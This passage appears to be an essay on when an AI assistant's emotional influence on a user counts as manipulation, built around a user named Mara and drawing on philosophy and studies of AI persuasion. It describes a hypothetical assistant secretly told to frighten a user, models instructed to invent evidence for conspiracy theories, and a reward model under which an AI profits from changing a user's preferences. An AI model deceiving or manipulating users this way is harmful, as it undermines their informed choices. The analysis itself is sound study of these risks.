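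Even a fitting fear can cause trouble, because emotions limit the information people take into account and the options they consider, an idea Noggle takes from the philosopher Ronald de Sousa. This narrowing is useful when a tornado is approaching. But Mara needs to compare two years of her life under each option, and an assistant that keeps returning to the worst visit makes this harder, even if her fear is justified. If the assistant also urged her to write to the employer while she was still upset, that would be a sign that it was using the fear to get a particular answer.

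### What replaces intention when the influencer is an AI

Noggle defined manipulation by the manipulator's intention partly so that the manipulator, at least, could always tell whether an act was manipulative. With an AI, there may be no such person. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes an algorithm that tries out different content and notifications and keeps whatever makes people vote for a certain candidate or spend longer on a platform. It might end up using methods that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them.

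Some philosophers say that manipulation requires no intention, while others say that it does and that AI systems can manipulate only in a looser sense. Others suggest holding the designers responsible if they didn't take enough care to prevent manipulation. Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, thinks we have to ask how to evaluate an influence even when no identifiable human intention explains it.

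Manipulation may not require a clear intention, even in people. The philosopher Kate Manne describes Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. Joan doesn't consciously intend to make them feel guilty, but her presents still seem to be an attempt to do so. Marcia Baron argues that manipulators need only aim to get their way and be reckless about how they do it.

Someone judging an AI's reply can examine its causes whether or not the system has intentions. Three of these causes are the model's training objective, the operator's interest and the user's request, and they might partly take the place of the intentions we consider when judging people.

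The training objective is what the training process rewarded. Suppose a company trained its model to produce replies that users rated highly, and users preferred replies that moved them. The model might then tend to write moving scenes whether or not they helped anyone to decide. One of Sunstein's test cases is a social media platform that wants to maximise engagement. Its AI learns which videos each user is most likely to click on, and some users seem to become addicted, which can happen without anyone at the company intending it.

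A training objective can help explain a pattern across many conversations, but it is a poor guide to any single reply. The same objective might produce both a frightening scene and a useful comparison of flight prices. A model may also behave in ways its objective didn't call for. Mara, like most users, can't find out exactly what the company rewarded.

The operator is whoever offers the assistant to users. Suppose Mara's current employer provides it to staff and would rather not have to replace her. If the employer has instructed the assistant to discourage people from leaving, that instruction comes close to the kind of intention Noggle had in mind.

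Without an instruction, the operator's interest is much weaker evidence. An employer may hope that Mara stays and still provide an assistant that gives balanced advice, and an operator with nothing to gain may run a model that frightens people. Klenk points out that even a system with good aims, such as healthier behaviour, may use manipulative means.

The user's request partly determines what the reply should do. If Mara asks for the worst that could happen if she goes, she has little reason to complain that the answer is frightening. If she asks for help deciding, she can expect the assistant to describe things because they bear on the decision. But asking for the worst doesn't make the resulting fear fit the facts, so the assistant should still tell her if the same thing could happen just as easily at home.

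A request can also be manipulative. If Mara's aunt asked the assistant to write a message to scare Mara into staying, the aunt would intend to manipulate Mara, and the assistant would be helping her do it.

The user's request is therefore the best standard for judging what a reply should have done, and the operator's instructions are the best evidence that a person is manipulating the user. But neither shows why the assistant chose this particular scene. For that, Klenk's question of whether the influencer would have chosen a different method is more useful, because a judge can investigate it without deciding whether an AI has a mind.

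The judge could resend Mara's original message to the assistant, adding that the doctor expects her father to recognise her on every visit for the next three years. If the assistant now leaves out the scene at the door, or says that such a visit is very unlikely, its choice of scene probably depended on the facts. If it writes the scene anyway, or replaces it with another frightening one that is just as unlikely, it seems to produce fear whether or not there is anything to fear. One trial proves little, since the model can answer the same message differently each time, but a consistent pattern over many trials would be good evidence of what Klenk calls negligence. Such negligence would count against the reply even if the company had meant no harm.

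### Applying the theories to Mara's reply

Suppose Mara has given the assistant the doctor's estimates and asked for help deciding. In an honest version of the vivid reply, the assistant says it will describe a difficult visit because she doesn't seem to have pictured one. It states the one-in-ten chance of such a visit both before and after describing it, and adds that the chance would be the same if she stayed. It then describes the time with her father that she would lose by going. If the doctor had ruled out such a visit, the assistant would have left out the scene.

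In a dishonest version, her employer has secretly instructed the assistant to discourage staff from leaving. The assistant gives her the same scene, word for word, with nothing alongside it, and introduces it as "what going could mean". It would have used any scene that seemed likely to frighten her into staying.

| Theory | Is the honest version manipulative? | Is the dishonest version manipulative? |
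|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason | No, she thinks about what she reads | No, she still reasons from what she reads |
| Subverting reason | No, she has what she needs to weigh the fear | Yes, the fear distorts how she weighs going |
| Any non-rational influence | Yes, it works partly through feeling | Yes, for the same reason |
| Hidden influence | No, the assistant explains its purpose | Yes, if hiding the purpose is enough |
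| Trickery (Noggle) | No, it aims at a fear that fits | Yes, if the employer knows the fear is misplaced |
| Pressure | No, it adds no cost to going | No, it adds no cost to going |
| Inducing a mistake | No, unless she panics anyway | Yes, she counts the fear against going |
| Carelessness (Klenk) | No, the scene depends on the facts | Yes, any frightening scene would have done |
| Disrespect for reflective choice (Sunstein) | No, it helps her to reflect | Yes, it tries to get round her judgment |

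## Asking whether the person endorses the influence

Philosophers may disagree about whether the assistant manipulated Mara, but the judge can also ask her what she thinks of its influence. Her answer seems to deserve special weight because the decision is hers. If she knows exactly what the assistant did and doesn't mind, it may seem meddlesome for anyone else to object.

The judge should ask separately whether she approves of the motive the reply left her with and of the process that produced it, because she can approve of one without the other. She might have asked for a frank account of the worst visit and be glad she read it, but see the dread it gave her as something to get over. Or she might be furious that her employer had secretly told the assistant to discourage her from leaving, yet grateful that she finally thought about how much time with her father she would miss.

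### Frankfurt on wanting to want

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the best-known account of endorsing a motive in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). Many animals have first-order desires, which are desires to do or not do something. People can also want to have certain desires or be rid of them, which Frankfurt called second-order desires. He used the term "second-order volition" for wanting a particular desire to be the one that moves you to act.

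Frankfurt's unwilling addict wants the drug but doesn't want to act on that desire. When he takes the drug anyway, he can say that "a force other than his own" moved him, a phrase quoted in course notes from Pomona College. Frankfurt contrasts him with a "wanton", who may also have conflicting desires but doesn't care which of them moves him. On this account, people have free will when the desire that moves them is the one they want to be moved by.

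Mara might want to decide based on her wish for time with her father, not her dread of being a stranger to him. If she acts on the dread anyway, she resembles the unwilling addict. But if she is content to act on it, Frankfurt's account gives no reason to object, wherever the dread came from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) calls accounts like this "coherentist", because their only test is whether a motive fits the person's own point of view. On a strict version, even an addict who couldn't resist the drug governs himself if he doesn't object to his addiction.

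### Christman's historical test

The philosopher John Christman thinks it also matters how a person came to have a motive. Mele's *History and Personal Autonomy* quotes the conditions Christman set out in 1991. Under these conditions, a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if they paid attention to how it developed and didn't resist, or wouldn't have resisted if they had paid attention. Their lack of resistance must not result from anything that inhibits self-reflection, and the reflection must be at least minimally rational.

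Those conditions concern the process. In *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, Christman asks instead how the person would feel about the motive itself if they learned how it arose. He imagines a woman devoted to revolutionary activities who discovers that she is devoted only because someone once kidnapped and tortured her, and that she had suppressed the memory. If she would disavow her commitment when she learned this, her autonomy is in question. By contrast, someone who thinks their upbringing was too strict passes the test if they still accept the character it gave them.

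A person fails the test only if they feel alienated from the motive, which is stronger than having doubts about it. They feel constricted by it as if by an outside force, and want to reject it, change it and resist its effects. Mara could pass even with mixed feelings about staying. She also needs to consider only one motive at a time, so she doesn't have to survey her whole character from a detached position.

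The test is hypothetical because it depends on how people would feel if they reflected. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Christman's book *The Politics of Persons*, this is too extreme, and autonomy requires at least some actual reflection. In Mara's case, actual reflection is also preferable for a practical reason. Mara is available to ask, and a judge who only imagines how she would react to learning about her employer's instruction can easily imagine whichever reaction suits the verdict.

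### Whether reflection finds the true self

Frankfurt and Christman both give authority to what people think of their motives on reflection. Christman admits that reflection can go wrong, giving the example of Jude in Thomas Hardy's *Jude the Obscure*. Jude is in love with his cousin Sue and breaks into a cold sweat at the thought of her leaving. But he is still married to someone else, so when he reflects on his feelings, he mistakes them for a relative's friendly concern. His jealousy is a better guide to what he wants than his considered opinion.

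Experiments suggest that most people don't identify someone's true self with their higher-order desires. In *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters* (2024), a post on The Experimental Philosophy Blog, Joshua Knobe describes Sandra, who craves heroin and wishes she didn't. Many people say the craving is no part of her true self, which fits Frankfurt's account. In a reversed case, Sandra is repelled by heroin but wishes she weren't, because her friends use it and she wants to fit in. People tend to see this aversion as part of her true self, even though she rejects it.

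Knobe argues that people identify someone's true self with whatever draws that person towards the good. To keep people's views about what is good from affecting their answers, he describes a student who stays up at night reading about one subject but always concludes, on reflection, that she should study another. He reports that most people see the desire that keeps her up as more a part of her true self than the one she endorses on reflection.

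Other studies support the part of this explanation about goodness. Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, reran two earlier experiments on a sample of 803 Americans. Participants thought that a person who had changed for the better was showing more of their true self than one who had changed for the worse. Liberals and conservatives also tended to see the true self in changes that matched their own politics. Earp, Skorburg and colleagues (2019), in *Addiction, Identity, Morality*, found something similar for addiction. On a scale from 0 (the same person) to 100 (a completely different person), participants rated a man who had become addicted to drugs at 74 on average and a man who had recovered at 65.

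None of this refutes Frankfurt, who was describing the structure of a person's will, not how observers talk about true selves. But the addict is a poor example to use in defending his account, since our reaction may come from our disapproval of heroin. Moral views could also sway anyone judging Mara's case. A friend who thinks good daughters stay at home will probably feel that the assistant brought out the real Mara if she stays and led her astray if she goes. The judge should record what Mara says about her motives and leave out what observers think she is like deep down.

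### When the influence changes the judge

The central objection to relying on endorsement is that an influence strong enough to change what someone wants may also change the standards by which they judge that influence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, brainwashers might give a person a motive and make them endorse it, and might even make the endorsements highly responsive to reasons.

An influence can lead a person to endorse it even without brainwashing. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* describes a woman whose society has taught her that women should be subordinate to men. When she thinks about her life, she judges it good and approves of her submissiveness. One could ask whether she also endorses the values behind that approval, but the same question then arises about that endorsement, and so on without end. Asking whether all her attitudes fit together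 doesn't help either, because, as Christman's *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991) points out, someone could manipulate an entire life so that it was perfectly coherent.

Christman replies that reflection doesn't count if something distorts it so that it can have only one result. His examples include drugs, intimidation, and an education that leaves someone with little chance to ask questions. That deals with the crudest cases. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia notes, it is very hard to say which influences distort a person's reasoning without relying on the idea of autonomy one is trying to explain.

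One scene about her father is unlikely to change Mara's standards that much. The danger is greater if she consults the assistant every evening for two years about her father, her work and her friends. She may gradually adopt its idea of what a good daughter does, and her approval of its advice would then be weak evidence that the advice was good.

### A model in which the AI can change the scoring

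Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give this problem a mathematical form. They start from a Markov decision process, a standard model in which a system repeatedly chooses an action, the world moves to a new state, and a fixed reward function scores the result. In their version, which they call a dynamic reward Markov decision process, the scoring can change. It has five parts:

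- S is the set of possible states of the world.
- Θ (theta) is the set of the person's possible cognitive states. A cognitive state, θ, includes anything that affects how they evaluate what the AI does, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions.
- A is the set of actions open to the AI.
- T gives the probability of each next state of the world and each next cognitive state, given the present ones and the AI's action.
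- R<sub>θ</sub> is the reward function of a person in cognitive state θ. It scores an action and its result as that person would.

Because T covers cognitive states as well as the world, the AI's action can change which reward function the person has. Carroll and colleagues call a situation "normatively ambiguous" if no way of behaving is best according to every reward function the person could come to have.

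Their simplest example is Bob, whose AI can either show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. In his natural state, Bob scores being shown one at −100, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores the next one at +100. Suppose doing nothing always scores 0, and the AI considers a policy of showing him one every round.

| Whose scores count | Total over two rounds | Total over three rounds | What the AI should do |
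|---|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | −100 − 100 = −200 | −300 | Nothing |
| Bob as he is in each round | −100 + 100 = 0 | −100 + 100 + 100 = +100 | Either over two rounds, show them over three |
| Bob as he is at the end | +100 + 100 = +200 | +300 | Show them |

The answers differ because the AI's actions determine what the later Bobs are like. At the start, Bob objects to every round, including those he would have enjoyed by the time they came. If each round's score comes from Bob as he is then, the AI takes a one-time penalty for changing him but gains in every later round, so the influence raises the total score if it goes on long enough. If only the final Bob's view matters, his original objection doesn't count. Carroll and colleagues compare this last standard to the usual way of training chatbots on human feedback, in which people rate replies after reading them.

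We should not always trust the earlier self. If Bob had been a conspiracy theorist when the AI met him, an AI that followed this rule would try to keep him one, and to convert him back if he ever recovered. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, but would hate the life once he had it. An AI that served only his original ambition would keep encouraging him to write poetry while he was miserable. Mara's earlier view is also an unreliable guide if she had never pictured her father's illness.

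We can't tell from Bob's scores whether to trust the earlier or the later Bob, either. If the AI had been teaching him the piano, and he had hated the first lesson and loved the rest, his scores could have been the same. Most people would then trust the later Bob. Carroll and colleagues make the same general point, that changing the story but not the model can make the influence seem desirable.

They compare eight notions of alignment, or standards for whether an AI is acting as the person wants. Three use the person's initial, current or final reward function, as in the table. Of the next four, one uses the reward functions the person would have had without the AI, one forbids the AI to alter how those would have developed, one considers only the next step, and one treats a single version of the person as correct. The eighth, ParetoUD, permits a behavior only if every version of the person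 that could come about would think it at least as good as the AI doing nothing. Among the permitted behaviors, it selects one that can't be improved for any version without making it worse for another.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight either risk rewarding undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical. ParetoUD would leave the AI with nothing to do in Bob's case. They suspect there may be no definitive answer to what is best for a person whose preferences change, so designers will have to choose between helping very cautiously and making contestable judgments about which influences are acceptable. They are still fairly hopeful, because people help one another acceptably without settling the question.

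These toy examples show that "whatever the user approves of" is not yet a standard, because it doesn't specify when the user must approve. They can't show how often real assistants influence people in these ways. The cautious rule is less restrictive for Mara than for Bob. She would probably want the doctor's estimate whether she was leaning towards going or staying, so the assistant can give it to her without deciding which version of her to believe. But the rule has the odd consequence of giving every possible version of her a veto, including one whom an earlier conversation had frightened into avoiding the subject.

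### Consent, and preferences about changing

One reply to the problem of the altered judge is to ask for people's consent before the influence changes them. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and help her order fast food. Both requests are sincere, and consent in advance lets the earlier one override the later one. People may also not yet understand what they are agreeing to, just as Millgram's reader of light verse couldn't have known when he opened Yeats.

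Consent is more useful when it concerns the method. Mara can't say in advance how she will feel after reading about a difficult visit, but she can agree to let the assistant describe one if it also gives the odds and describes an ordinary visit. Her original request for help deciding was too vague to count as agreement to read a page of frightening detail.

*Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two kinds of attitude that could guide an assistant here. Meta-preferences are about which preferences to have, as when people wish they didn't have racist instincts. Preference-change preferences are about how one's preferences form. Mara might be happy to have her mind changed by a novel or a talk with her father's doctor, but not by an advertisement, even if all three would lead her to the same decision.

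These attitudes vary from person to person, which is a reason to ask about them. Franklin and colleagues note that some people may feel their true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of life rather than in calm reflection, so a judge can't assume that Mara would rather have a table than a story. Christman goes further, arguing that for any process one might want to prohibit, he can imagine someone who autonomously wants to form their choices that way. A smoker who asks a hypnotist to take away her craving is a realistic example.

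Preferences about how one changes are the best of the advance safeguards, because Mara can have them without predicting what she will end up wanting. Carroll and colleagues accept that their model can't represent such preferences directly, and suggest extending it so that a reward function can also score the change from one reward function to another. This wouldn't solve the original problem, because an AI could bring about these preferences as easily as any others. After two years of evening conversations, Mara might have become quite comfortable letting the assistant tell her what matters, so it helps to have a record of what she said about this early on. Franklin and colleagues add that a weak meta-preference shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary one. One casual remark that she disliked sentimental writing, for example, hardly cancels Mara's wish to be with her father.

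### Disclosure as a test

The remaining reply is to tell the person everything and then ask whether they approve. This assumes that covert influence works only while the person is unaware of it. In the dishonest version of Mara's reply, the scene at the door moves her partly because she assumes the assistant chose it for a good reason, such as that the visit was likely if she went. When she learns that it would have used any scene frightening enough to keep her from leaving, she loses that reason to take the scene seriously. If she then no longer wants to stay, her wish depended on not knowing how the scene was chosen, and she can't endorse it once she knows.

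The argument works against influences that need secrecy, but not every hidden influence needs it. Mara might not notice that a list began with her father, and might not mind when someone pointed it out. Franklin and colleagues report another objection, by the philosopher Ben Colburn, that also covers these cases. People who are unaware of the process that gave them a preference can't correctly understand why they have it. So if Mara approves before disclosure, she is approving of something she misunderstands. She may approve again once she knows more, but only that second answer is good evidence of whether she endorses the influence.

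The test is fair only if Mara is told specifically what the assistant did and left out, who instructed it, and what they stood to gain. A line in the terms of service that replies may reflect the provider's interests does not give her this information. The disclosure should come from someone other than the assistant, because the assistant might present its own conduct persuasively.

Even then, a person's approval doesn't prove that the influence wasn't manipulative. Christman notes that conditioning could be so strong that a person would still identify with a desire after learning where it came from. Janice's cancelled holiday also showed that knowing about an influence doesn't always stop it from working.

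Rejection after disclosure can mislead too, because examining a motive can weaken it even when nothing is wrong with it. Christman imagines someone who announces at breakfast that she has been reflecting on her commitment to her partner. Even if she has decided that she is more committed than ever, the announcement may shake them both. Mara might similarly lose some of her warmth towards her father after a week of analysing why she rings him on Sundays. Spite towards her employer might also lead her to drop the idea of staying. The judge should ask again once Mara has calmed down.

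Rejection is still more informative than acceptance. *What Justifies Judgments of Inauthenticity?* notes that it is very difficult to verify whether someone endorses a desire, and instead proposes a negative standard. We may judge a desire inauthentic if we have sufficient reason to believe the person would disapprove of having it after informed and critical reflection. If Mara still rejects her dread once she knows the facts and is no longer angry, that counts heavily against the dread, but her accepting it would mean only that the judge had not found this kind of fault.

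### Asking Mara four times

The judge can combine these ideas by questioning Mara before and after the reply, each time with and without disclosure. The judge first asks whether the assistant may try to influence her in this way, and afterwards whether she approves of what it did and of the motive it left her with. The table compares the honest version of the vivid reply, which gives the odds and explains why it describes the visit, with the dishonest version her employer arranged.

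| | Without disclosure | With disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Before the reply | Honest: yes, a description might help. Dishonest: yes, for the same reason. | Honest: yes, if it gives the odds. Dishonest: no, not on her employer's instructions. |
| After the reply | Honest: yes, she is glad she read it. Dishonest: yes, she is just as glad. | Honest: yes, and she still wants more time with her father. Dishonest: no, and she no longer trusts the dread. |

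Without disclosure, Mara gives the same answers to both versions, so asking whether she found the reply helpful can't distinguish them. Users sometimes give high ratings to chatbots that mislead them.

Her answers to the honest version are reassuring, above all because she agreed to the method knowing what it was and before feeling its effects. Her answers to the dishonest version are damning because she approved only while she didn't know what was going on, and disapproved when she knew, both beforehand and afterward. If she condemned her employer but still wanted to stay because she would miss the visits, the process would still be indefensible, but she could reasonably keep that motive for staying.

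She might also agree in advance to the honest version, knowing what it involved, and later wish she could get rid of the dread. In that case, nobody has deceived her or ignored her wishes. But she doesn't endorse the dread, so she shouldn't base her decision on it, and the assistant shouldn't appeal to it again.

The hardest case to interpret is one in which an informed person refuses the influence beforehand but endorses it afterwards. Suppose Mara had said she didn't want to read about her father's decline, the assistant described it anyway, and she is now glad it did. She may have learned something she had been avoiding, or she may be like Bob, who also approved once the AI had changed him. Her four answers can't show which, so the judge has to go back to the other evidence, including whether the change came from something she already cared about. Either way, her later gratitude doesn't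 show that the assistant was entitled to ignore her refusal.

The judge is often too late to ask Mara the questions that should come before the reply. The judge may find the answers in her earlier messages, for instance if she asked the assistant to stick to figures or to be blunt. Otherwise, the judge can describe the method to people in a similar position who haven't read the reply, and ask whether they would agree to it. If they would refuse, the judge has reason to examine Mara's approval more closely, though she may simply differ from them in how she likes to make decisions.

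## Checking whether the person can revise the result

Mara might endorse the influence only because it changed the standards she judges it by, so the judge can also ask whether she can still change her mind. People often say that an acceptable influence should be reversible, but they mean several different things by "reversible".

### Four meanings of reversibility

When people say that a person can revise the result, they sometimes mean that the person can leave the conversation. Mara can close the assistant halfway through the scene at the door. But she may still lie awake thinking about it, so being free to leave doesn't mean she can get rid of the motive.

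Others ask whether the motive survives after the vivid impression fades. If Mara can barely remember the scene a month later and still wants to stay, her wish no longer depends on how the assistant described the visit. Yet a motive can outlast the impression and still be mistaken. The psychologist Martin Seligman fell ill one night after eating steak with béarnaise sauce. He soon learned that stomach flu had caused the illness, but the sauce tasted repellent to him long afterwards.

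Seligman's aversion did not weaken when he learned that it rested on a mistake. Even when a motive does weaken in this way, it may be too late to act. Mara might turn the job down, learn that her father is just as likely to forget her if she stays, and find that the employer has already hired someone else. Donations raise the same problem. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that the AI systems got people to give more real money to charity. A donor who had second thoughts might not be able to get the money back.

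Finally, by "reversible" people may mean that the action can be undone. If the employer let Mara withdraw a refusal within two weeks, she could undo her decision but might still feel the dread that led to it. A company that calls its assistant's influence reversible because users can close the app therefore promises very little.

### Good changes that people can't take back

An influence can be acceptable even if it can't be reversed, because most learning can't be reversed either. Someone who has seen how a magic trick works can't go back to being baffled by it. Mara can't undo her realization that her father might take her for a stranger, and being able to undo it wouldn't improve her understanding.

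The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches people something they could only learn by having it and also changes what they care about. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), Paul imagines someone with a chance to become a vampire. Friends who have already done it say they love their new lives, but they are judging as vampires. The person deciding can't know what being a vampire would be like, or whether they would want the same things afterwards. Becoming a parent is a more familiar example.

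Paul argues that people can't choose such experiences by working out how much they would enjoy them. They can instead ask whether they want to discover what their new life and new preferences would be like.

Both of Mara's options might be transformative. After two years abroad, home might seem small to her, and after two years of looking after her father, she might find it hard to believe she once cared so much about the job. An assistant that avoided every irreversible change could not help her choose either one.

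### Misleading influence that a correction can undo

Influence can also be wrong even when it is easy to undo. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. Only those with ratings between 25 and 75 stayed in the study, and each talked to a language model randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory. An automated fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false.

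The instructions allowed the model to invent evidence in three of the experiments and required it to use only accurate and truthful arguments in the other. A typical conversation lasted five to ten minutes.

| Experiment | Model | Change when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (1,092 people) | GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| 2 (814 people) | Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
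| 3 (818 people) | GPT-4o told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| 4 (1,272 people, including those who talked to GPT-5.2) | Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| | Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

In the first two experiments, the model was about as good at misleading people as at informing them. Very large changes were more common when it argued against a theory. In the first experiment, 16% of participants who heard the case against moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case in favour. Unlike the other models, GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory even when instructed to promote it, and confidence fell by 14 points.

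In the first experiment, participants rated the misleading version's arguments at 4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.84 for the version that argued against the theory. They also said the misleading version gave them more new information and was more collaborative, and they thought the two versions were about equally unbiased. Their trust in AI rose more after the misleading conversation. The second experiment produced similar ratings. But a combined analysis of all four experiments, limited to conversations in which the model followed its instructions, found higher ratings for the version that argued against the theory. The paper doesn't reconcile these results, so the advantage for the misleading version is best supported for GPT-4o in the first two experiments.

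Afterwards, people who had heard the case for a theory read a notice that the AI might have used false information. They then talked to a fresh copy of GPT-4o, which had the full transcript and rebutted each false claim. In the first experiment, their confidence fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. In the second, it fell by 15.4 points, to 3.2 points below its starting level. Correction also reversed the effect in the fourth experiment.

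The misleading conversation would have wronged people who hadn't agreed to join an experiment, even if its effects could be undone in a few minutes.

It is also unclear how well correction would work in everyday life. Participants were corrected immediately and nobody checked later whether the effect lasted, so the experiments can't show what happens to a belief that someone has held for weeks. Outside an experiment, few people get a notice that a chatbot may have deceived them, along with a list of its false claims. Participants also already doubted these beliefs, whereas a motive such as Mara's dread might be harder to change.

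Correcting false claims would also leave some of the influence in place. In the first three experiments, most of the claims GPT-4o made in support of a theory were accurate, but in the fourth, most of Gemini's and Grok's were false. Confidence in the theory rose even in the quarter of GPT-4o's conversations with the most accurate claims, by 10.7 points in the first experiment, 11.5 in the second and 5.1 in the third. GPT-4o could mislead by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out context. Mara's scene at the door contained no false statement, so she would need someone to correct the impression it gave.

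The fourth experiment also showed that beliefs can change without much effect on what people intend to do. Participants wrote a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. The proportion who would post something supporting the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points after a model argued against it. That proportion rose by less than nine points after Claude, Gemini or Grok promoted the theory, and none of these increases was statistically significant.

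### From reversibility to revisability

The right test is therefore whether the motive is revisable, meaning that the person can still question, correct or give it up. Reversibility is related, but it is the wrong test. The man who discovered Yeats can't undo having read him, but he can read more poetry and decide that he overrated the poem. A member of a cult may be unable to reconsider in this way. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, similarly describes persuasion as giving people reasons "they can inspect (and of course reject)".

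A motive can be revisable even if the person can't drop it at will. Most parents couldn't stop loving their children if they tried, but they can ask what that love requires of them, and they can learn that they were wrong about what a child needs.

A motive also shouldn't change whenever someone challenges it. One participant in Costello and colleagues' second experiment began 49% confident that the government uses aircraft trails to control people's behaviour. Their confidence rose to 99% after the misleading conversation and fell to 10% after the correction. They may have reasoned well, since learning that an advocate had to invent evidence is a reason to doubt the claim, or they may have believed whoever spoke last. We can't tell which from the ratings alone.

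A revisable motive should change in response to relevant information, not repetition. The odds the doctor gives should weaken Mara's dread of going, but another frightening scene that tells her nothing new shouldn't strengthen it.

In the essay sequence *The Value Change Problem*, Nora Ammann defends a related standard, arguing that AI systems must not cause illegitimate changes in people's values or prevent legitimate ones. Ammann judges whether a change is legitimate by how it came about, not by whether the new values are good.

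Ammann illustrates this with three people who come to love jazz. One suspects he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening to jazz and going to concerts. Another joins a cult that uses coercion and drugs to make its members love jazz. A third watches jazz videos that a recommendation system keeps offering and becomes obsessed. Ammann thinks the important differences are how far each person directed the process and whether they could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. On this view, the cult's influence is illegitimate, while the recommendation system is a mixed case.

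This standard concerns the person's control during the change, whereas revisability concerns what they can do afterwards. Mara could read the scene at the door in two minutes, which gives her little time to redirect anything, so being able to question the result matters more. If she talked to the assistant every evening for two years, being able to change course along the way would matter just as much.

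Mara's older motives should also be open to revision, which is the other half of Ammann's claim. An assistant that remembered Mara as ambitious might fit every answer to that description and keep her from noticing that she had come to care less about her career. A judge who relied too heavily on the record of what she used to want could make the same mistake.

### Whether people argue back

People may never try to question an influence, even when they are able to. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. The researchers told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to a person, but a language model wrote all the replies and always argued against the participant's original view.

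People who thought they were talking to an AI disagreed less, used fewer words such as "but" and "however", and gave fewer reasons for their own position. They also changed their minds more. In pilot studies, people had rated AI harder to persuade than humans, and many thought its position was fixed in advance. Tomaino suggests that participants therefore saw little point in arguing with it. When the researchers told participants that the AI could be persuaded, or asked them to try to persuade it, they argued more and its persuasive advantage shrank. The AI lost that advantage when participants read a message they couldn't answer.

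Other evidence points the opposite way. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, had a chatbot argue with people who believed conspiracy theories about COVID-19. People's confidence in the theories fell by about 7 points when the researchers called the chatbot an AI, and by nearly twice as much when they called it a human. There was no clear difference in how much people argued back. The researchers excluded 87 people who doubted that they were talking to a human, which may have removed some of the hardest people to persuade. An earlier study, *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that such conversations worked even when people thought the AI was human. According to Ballot and colleagues, that study found no meaningful difference between the two labels.

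The effect of the label probably depends on the subject and on what people think of AI at the time, so Mara won't necessarily be less guarded with an assistant than with a friend. But Tomaino's explanation of why arguing matters is still useful. People who argue have to recall reasons for what they already thought, and Mara might not remember why she wanted the job until she had to defend wanting it.

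Arguing can also make people stubborn, because the reasons they give strengthen the opinion they started with. If they rebut every point, they don't revise that opinion at all. Mara could make her best objections to the assistant's reply, ask for an answer to each, and then note which objections she still finds convincing.

### Governing how preferences change over time

A person who can question each reply may still drift a long way over many conversations. Ruan (2026) notes in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* that a system can become very good at satisfying wants it helped to produce.

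*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) proposes that designers should govern how people's values develop instead of treating their preferences as fixed targets. It treats this as a control problem in which, as in Carroll and colleagues' model, a system's actions change the person as well as the world. The aim is to keep that development coherent, endorsed on reflection, grounded in good information and protected from manipulation, and for it to leave the person more capable when the future is uncertain.

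They distinguish short-term wants, practical goals, commitments that are part of someone's identity, and abstract values. This could help a judge decide which changes to examine most closely. An assistant that gives Mara a craving for noodles affects little else in her life, but one that changes her idea of what a good daughter is could affect many of her later decisions.

Kanwal and Tran also cite research showing that people often come to value an option more after choosing it, especially when they were unsure beforehand. If Mara turns down the job, she may be content a year later partly because she stayed. The judge could then infer little from her contentment about whether the scene at the door had been fair, so the best time to test her motive is before she acts on it.

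The proposal's rule protecting people from manipulation needs an account of what manipulation is. Coherence can also conflict with revisability, because people who are rethinking something important are often inconsistent for a while. A system that kept Mara's values coherent might stop her from changing them. A system that steers how her values develop also has much more power over her than one that answers her questions.

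*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) also argues that preferences change too much to be the target for a general-purpose assistant. It proposes that the assistant instead meet the standards of a good assistant, as negotiated and agreed by the people concerned. This seems a safer aim, because an assistant can tell Mara the odds and encourage her to reconsider without deciding what sort of person she should become. But hundreds of replies that each meet those standards might together change her outlook, so she would still need to compare what she wants now with what she wanted earlier and ask what explains the difference.

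### What revisability misses

A person's ability to revise a motive doesn't show where it came from. An advertisement might suddenly make Mara want a sports car. She could drop that wish the next morning even if she couldn't have reached it by sound deliberation from what she cared about before.

A person's ability to revise the result also doesn't excuse whoever influenced them. If Mara's employer secretly had the assistant frighten her, the employer couldn't defend itself by saying that she was free to ring the doctor, because that would make her responsible for undoing its deception.

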